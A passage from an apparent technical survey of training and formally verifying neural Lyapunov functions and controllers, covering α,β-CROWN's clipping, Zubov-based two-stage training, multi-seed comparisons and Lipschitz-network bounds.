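The choice of verifier alone can change proof times substantially, as in the earlier comparison with Wu and colleagues' mixed-integer solver. α,β-CROWN has since become faster on Lyapunov problems, mainly because *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to discard parts of a box that the verifier has already proved.

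An inconclusive bound still contains useful information. Suppose CROWN finds that g(x) ≤ c·x + d on a box, and the right side is positive somewhere in it. The condition is then unproved only at states where c·x + d > 0, and the verifier can cut away much of the rest. For each coordinate i with cᵢ ≠ 0, it computes

−(d + Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(cⱼlⱼ, cⱼhⱼ)) / cᵢ.

If cᵢ is positive, no unproved state lies below this value, so it can replace the lower edge lᵢ when it is larger. If cᵢ is negative, no unproved state lies above this value, so it can replace the upper edge hᵢ when it is smaller. The result is the smallest box that contains all the unproved states.

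Clipping helps in the earlier example, q(x) = −0.5 − ReLU(2x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. CROWN's first bound was 0.5 − 2x, and the verifier needed two splits to prove that q is never positive. With clipping, c = −2 and d = 0.5 give a new upper edge of 0.25. The ReLU is always off on the box from 0 to 0.25, so the bound is exactly −0.5 and the proof needs no splits.

Clipping should be especially helpful on boxes that cross the edge of a certified region. Suppose such a box runs from 0 to 1 in one coordinate. If the bound on V proves that states above 0.6 lie outside the region, and the bound on the decrease proves that the decrease condition holds below 0.5, then only the states from 0.5 to 0.6 still need to be checked.

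Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it replaces the unproved set with a box. Their second procedure, complete clipping, uses the linear constraint itself to tighten the range of each neuron. Let a·x + e be the neuron's linear lower bound and p·x + q ≤ 0 the constraint, on a box with centre x̂ and half-widths rⱼ. The smallest value of a·x + e on the constrained part of the box equals

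max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βp)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βpⱼ| rⱼ + e + βq.

This function of the single number β is concave and consists of straight pieces, so the verifier can find its maximum exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. When there are several constraints, it adjusts one β at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

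Across their benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 percent. The α,β-CROWN team reports a smaller gain for neural Lyapunov functions in the 2025 competition report, saying that clipping can cut both the problem size and the total running time by over 50 percent. Halving the running time would still leave a factor of 2.4 of the 4.8 unexplained, and Shi and colleagues do not mention whether they used clipping. But a speedup of that size makes verification times from 2024 a poor baseline for a network verified in late 2025.

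GenBaB, which splits operations inside the model, probably did not affect the comparison, because Yang et al. and Shi et al. both configured α,β-CROWN to split the state space instead. Neither version of the CT-BaB paper includes a Lyapunov proof that uses GenBaB's splits, so the experiments do not show how much time those splits would save.

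## Attack-based training with better data, 2025 and 2026

A faster verifier helps every training method, including those that compute no bounds during training. Four of the five people who wrote the 2026 α,β-CROWN tutorial had returned to attack-based training a year earlier, in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Their method leaves certified bounds out of the loss and changes which states the networks train on. They also reran the methods of Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues with five random seeds per system, which is the closest there is to a direct comparison of the two approaches.

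They give two reasons why earlier attack-based methods certify small regions. Attacks can help repair a controller that almost works, but if the initial controller is poor, they find counterexamples faster than training removes them. The designer also has to choose the region of interest in advance, and the certified region can't extend beyond it.

### A function that marks the whole region of attraction

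The two-stage method works in continuous time. If f(x) is the velocity of the closed loop at state x, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), which must be negative. Many functions V satisfy this condition on some small region. Zubov's theorem, from the mid-twentieth century, describes one that satisfies it on the entire region of attraction.

Take a state x, follow its trajectory forever, and add up a power of its distance from the target along the way. The total is finite if the state converges quickly enough and infinite if it never converges. Squashing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives

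W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs from now to infinity. W is 0 at the target, below 1 inside the region of attraction and 1 outside it. As time passes, the remaining total shrinks at the rate ‖x‖ᵖ, so

dW/dt = −a (1 − W²) ‖x‖ᵖ.

For example, suppose x changes at the rate −x + x³. It converges to 0 exactly when it starts between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 at x = ±1, the endpoints of that interval.

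Li and colleagues train V, a network with a sigmoid at its output, to behave like W. One loss term penalises departures from the differential equation. Another uses short simulations. After a time T, the rest of the total is already contained in V at the new state, so V(x) should equal

tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ V(x(T))),

with the integral now running only from 0 to T. Training therefore doesn't have to simulate trajectories until they converge, and even T = 0.01 seconds helped. Further terms keep V small at the target, push it towards 1 on the boundary of a box twice as wide as the training box, and train the controller to make V fall faster. All of them are evaluated at single states.

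### Where the training states come from

Nearly all random samples from a large box fall outside the region of attraction. For the cart-pole system, the final region fills less than 1 percent of the training box. Training only on states outside the current estimate of the region can make the estimate collapse towards the target, while states inside it provide no training signal to enlarge it. The first stage therefore uses gradient steps to collect one batch of states with V below a threshold c close to 1, and another with V as close to 1 as possible.

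Li and colleagues enlarge the box at regular intervals during training. They simulate trajectories from inside the current estimate and keep those that converge. The new box contains every state these trajectories pass through, plus a margin on all sides. For the pendulum with a strong motor, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second.

The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training. A PGD attack maximises

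min{∇V(x)·f(x), V(x) − c′, c − V(x)},

which is positive only at states where V lies between c′ and c and fails to fall. The lower threshold c′ leaves out a neighbourhood of the target. Training then lowers ∇V·f at the worst states found, while a penalty holds V roughly in place at the target and on the edge of the box, so that the repair does not undo the first stage.

α,β-CROWN runs only after training and checks the earlier continuous-time condition with two levels of V, between which V must fall. It needs no bisection. Instead, it attacks the box with the worst bound, and if it finds a violation near one of the levels, it moves that level just far enough to exclude it. The band between the levels only ever gets narrower, so boxes that have already passed stay verified and one run is enough.

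### Five seeds on each system

The table gives the average volume of the region, followed by the number of successful runs out of five. A dash means Li and colleagues did not run the method on that system.

| System | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.36 (4) | 20.2 (4) | 57.6 (5) |
| Double integrator | 18.2 (3) | 130.3 (3) | 302.5 (5) |
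| Pendulum, strong motor | 70.6 (5) | 487.5 (4) | 2,946.5 (5) |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 217.3 (3) | 306.3 (2) | 1,169.2 (5) |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 24.1 (5) | 15.3 (3) | 122.0 (5) |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 14.9 (5) | 12.5 (5) | 73.8 (5) |
| Cart with pole | – | 0.93 (1) | 306.1 (5) |
| Model aircraft | – | 49.9 (4) | 19,100 (5, attacks only) |
| Planar quadrotor | 2.33 (5) | 44.5 (4) | 6.64 million (5, attacks only) |

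On the seven systems where both earlier methods ran, CT-BaB's average region was larger on five and smaller on the two path-tracking tasks. It did not succeed more often than the attack-based method on any of them, and overall it succeeded in 25 of 35 runs, compared with 30 of 35 for the attack-based method. Four of CT-BaB's five runs on the cart with a pole failed. The overall gap of five runs could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that training against bounds makes success more reliable.

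The reruns also show that a single published result can differ greatly from the average over reruns. For the pendulum with a strong motor, Yang and colleagues' own network has a region of 239, more than three times the average in the rerun, so the ratio of 487.5 to 70.6 overstates CT-BaB's advantage there. For the weaker motor, CT-BaB's published region was 457.9, about 50% larger than its average in the rerun.

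The two-stage method succeeded in every run and had the largest region on every system, but much of the difference in size comes from the training box. The earlier methods trained on a fixed box. For the pendulum, that box has a volume of 576, so no method confined to it could have come near the two-stage region of 2,946.5. For the quadrotor, the fixed box has a volume of about 2,700, and the two-stage region of 6.64 million is more than 2,000 times as large. Nothing about CT-BaB rules out an expanding box, but Li and colleagues did not try combining the two.

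The systems also differ slightly. Both earlier methods work in discrete time, and their pendulum moves in steps of 0.05 seconds. At 120 radians per second, a speed the two-stage box includes, it would turn 6 radians in one step, so the model would poorly represent a real pendulum. Li and colleagues chose discrete-time baselines because they found an error in the two continuous-time methods they considered. In both, the controller could output the wrong command at the target, in which case the target was not an equilibrium.

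Success also means different things in different rows. For the two-stage method on the six-dimensional systems, it means that a strong attack found no violation. A quadrotor in three-dimensional space, with 12 state variables, did not meet even that standard, because longer attacks often still found counterexamples after extended training. The evidence for it is more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

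The better data also made training slower, although attack-based training is usually the faster option. Training took 51 minutes on average for the pendulum with a strong motor and 4.9 hours for the planar quadrotor. Shi and colleagues report 1.7 minutes and 1.5 hours for CT-BaB, though on a fixed box and probably on different hardware.

### What happened without the first stage

Li and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on the cart with a pole and the planar quadrotor. When they skipped the first stage and trained only with attacks and the expanding box, every network failed both formal verification and the attack test, and the simulated trajectories did not all converge. The same happened when they ran both stages but used random samples in the first.

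With only the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test but failed the attack test. The controller was apparently already stabilising the system, but V did not yet prove it. After the second stage, V passed the attack test in every run, and on the cart with a pole it also passed formal verification.

This is good evidence that the choice of training states matters. It is weaker evidence against training on attacks, because Yang and colleagues' method also does that and succeeded in all five quadrotor runs in the five-seed comparison. The attack-only variant had neither the Zubov loss nor Yang and colleagues' term for enlarging the region, so its training had little to guide it toward a good region. None of the variants had a certified bound in the loss.

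### Why the gradient of V is hard to bound

On the two-dimensional systems, α,β-CROWN finished each proof in 3 to 4 seconds, while the solver dReal took between 114 seconds and almost 11 hours. On the cart with a pole, α,β-CROWN took 76,443 seconds, or more than 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. For the planar quadrotor, a run of 209,504 seconds, or 58 hours, proved only that trajectories cannot leave the set where V is at most 0.2. That proof covers only states where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, so it does not show that V decreases inside the set. CT-BaB's quadrotor proof also did not establish convergence, but it did show that V never increases in the region.

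Li and colleagues blame the many multiplications in the continuous-time condition. The rate ∇V·f is a sum of products, one for each state variable, and both factors in each product depend on the state. A linear bound treats the factors as if they varied independently within their ranges, so it can miss cancellation between the products.

A spiral in the plane shows the effect. Let x₁ have velocity −x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂ have velocity −x₂ − 5x₁, and let V = x₁² + x₂². Then

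∇V·f = 2x₁(−x₁ + 5x₂) + 2x₂(−x₂ − 5x₁) = −2x₁² − 2x₂²,

because the two terms in x₁x₂ cancel. On the box where both coordinates run from 0.5 to 1, the true maximum is −1. The standard linear envelope offers two upper bounds for each product. Depending on which ones the verifier picks, its bound on the sum is between 0.5 and 2.5, so the box fails. (A suitable mixture of the bounds would pass.) Halving both edges gives four boxes that all pass even with the worst choice, but the same cuts in six dimensions give 64.

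When V is a network, its gradient is a product of the weight matrices of all layers and the slopes of the activation functions between them, and these slopes change with the state. Bounding this gradient requires linear bounds for products and for the derivatives of the activations, which standard bound propagation does not provide, as *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) points out for barrier functions. In discrete time, the Lyapunov condition depends only on the values of V, so the verifier never has to bound the gradient.

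Some of this looseness can be removed without retraining. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², and α,β-CROWN could already bound it by combining its bounds for tanh and for squares. Li and colleagues found the result too loose, so they bounded the bell-shaped slope directly with tangents and secants. The condition they describe also includes a factor that seems unnecessary. V is the sigmoid of a network N, so its gradient is V(1 − V)∇N, and the factor V(1 − V) is always positive. Checking that ∇N·f is negative would prove the same thing with one fewer product.

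The Zubov loss may make verification harder. In the equation for dW/dt, the factor 1 − W² goes to zero at the edge of the region of attraction, so the margin vanishes there as well as at the target. For the pendulum, the certified level was V = 0.98, where this factor is 0.04.

Neither stage's loss measures how much ∇V or the command varies within a box. Two pairs of networks with the same values and rates at every training state get the same loss, even if one needs a thousand times as many boxes. One would expect such training to lead to long verification times, like the 21 hours for the cart with a pole, but that result doesn't prove that the missing bounds were the cause. CT-BaB's network for the same system took 68 seconds to verify, but in discrete time and for a region with less than a two-hundredth of the volume. Adding a bound on ∇V·f to the second stage would test this more directly,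 starting from networks that already work.

### Robust performance from attacks alone

In 2026, another group took over the expanding box for a harder kind of guarantee. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, wanted controllers that still perform well when something disturbs the system or when the model is partly wrong. Let d be the disturbance at some step and e the output that should stay small. In their first experiment, V has to satisfy

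V(x′) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖².

Added up over time, this limits the total squared output to γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the starting value of V. The state must also stay inside the sublevel set for every disturbance within the allowed limits.

Write φ for a function that is positive where all these requirements hold. The training loss is

L = mean σ(−φ) at random states + mean σ(−φ) at attacked states + 0.1 × mean σ(V(z)/ρ − 1),

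where σ is the ReLU and the states z lie in a band around the edge of the region certified before training. The last term rewards a larger region in the same way as the corresponding term of Yang and colleagues. The threshold ρ is the smallest value of V that PGD finds on the boundary of the box. When attacks have found no violation for a set number of epochs, the box expands along converging trajectories, and training ends when it stops growing.

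Verification uses bisection on ρ. At each trial value, an attack first searches for a violation and, if it finds one, rejects the value without calling α,β-CROWN. Otherwise, the verifier checks that the state stays in the region, then that the performance condition holds. Junnarkar and colleagues also shrink the box around each trial region before verifying it, which tightens the bounds.

The experiments test the method on a discrete-time pendulum whose controller has two internal states. In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's limit acts on the torque. In the second, the torque that reaches the pendulum may differ from the command by up to 25 percent, and the proof establishes stability under any such error. The areas in the table are those of the certified region's projections onto angle and speed.

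| | Area, disturbance | Training + verification | Area, uncertain torque | Training + verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Only V trained | 10.8 | 3 + 33 min | 7.1 | 7 + 99 min |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 6 + 26 min | 8.1 | 19 + 96 min |

The first row is a classical method that replaces the sine and the motor limit with quadratic constraints. In the first experiment, verifying that method's controller and V with α,β-CROWN instead makes the region 51 times larger. Training then enlarges it by a further factor of 1.5, for a total factor of 78. Training started from the controller and quadratic V that the classical method had produced, so these experiments don't show whether the attacks would work from random weights.

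Before training, the largest region in which PGD found no violation and the largest region α,β-CROWN could certify had the same area, 8.2. After training, these areas were 13.1 and 12.5. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to looser bounds on the trained V, which contains a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. PGD may also have missed some violations. In either case, leaving the bounds out of training reduced the certified area by at most about 5 percent here. The effect on time may have been larger, since verification took 81 to 93 percent of the total time after training.

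### Making the networks easier to bound by design

In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues recommend certified training despite the results of the two-stage method. They write that heuristics can improve counterexample-guided training, but that producing a verifier-friendly model this way alone "remains a challenge". Kranzlmüller and colleagues, whose barrier training needs no separate verification, also favor certified training.

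Two other groups in 2026 trained on single states and used the form of the networks to tighten the bounds. In *Hyperlyve*, V is piecewise linear, so ∇V is constant within each linear region and ∇V·f no longer multiplies two varying quantities there. *Hyperlyve* also checks each region separately and returns a counterexample from every region that fails, which yields more training data than an ordinary verifier that stops at the first counterexample. For an early candidate V on a three-dimensional system, this gave 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

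*Hyperlyve*'s speed advantage over other verifiers depends on the system. For a pendulum with a neural controller, it checked a valid V in 6.5 seconds, compared with 6.9 for Vibecheck and 14.7 for α,β-CROWN. For a robot arm with two joints and four state variables, it took 143 seconds, while both other verifiers reached the one-hour limit on the same V. *Hyperlyve* also reran the two-stage method on this arm. Two runs certified only a vanishingly small region, and the others certified nothing. Training and verifying a V for the arm with *Hyperlyve* took 53 minutes. But *Hyperlyve* can't yet train controllers, only certify existing ones, so it avoids the part of the problem where attacks depend most on a good start.

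Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do train both networks. They start from a linear design and train on sampled states with a margin, but build the layers so that each network's output can never change faster than a chosen constant γ times the change in its input. This also limits how sharply the networks can curve. For one common type of layer, the second derivatives of a network with L layers are at most

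γ^(3/2) s (L − 1),

where s is the largest second derivative of the activation function, about 0.77 for tanh. The limit grows only in proportion to the depth. For ordinary networks with random weights, Wei and colleagues found that the corresponding limit grew much faster.

A limit H on the second derivatives of the stability condition gives the verifier a bound from a single point. If g is the function that must stay below zero, m the centre of a box and v the vector of its half-widths, then everywhere in the box

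g(x) ≤ g(m) + |∇g(m)|·v + ½ H ‖v‖².

A version that uses third derivatives has an error that shrinks with the cube of the box's width. These bounds need no propagation through the layers, and a GPU can evaluate them for many boxes at once. Wei and colleagues applied the method to six systems, including the planar quadrotor.

The constraint is harmless for V in one respect, because dividing V by a constant makes it as flat as required without changing where it decreases. A controller can't be rescaled this way. If γ is too small, the controller can't react strongly enough to stabilise the system, and if γ is large, the verifier's bounds become loose again.
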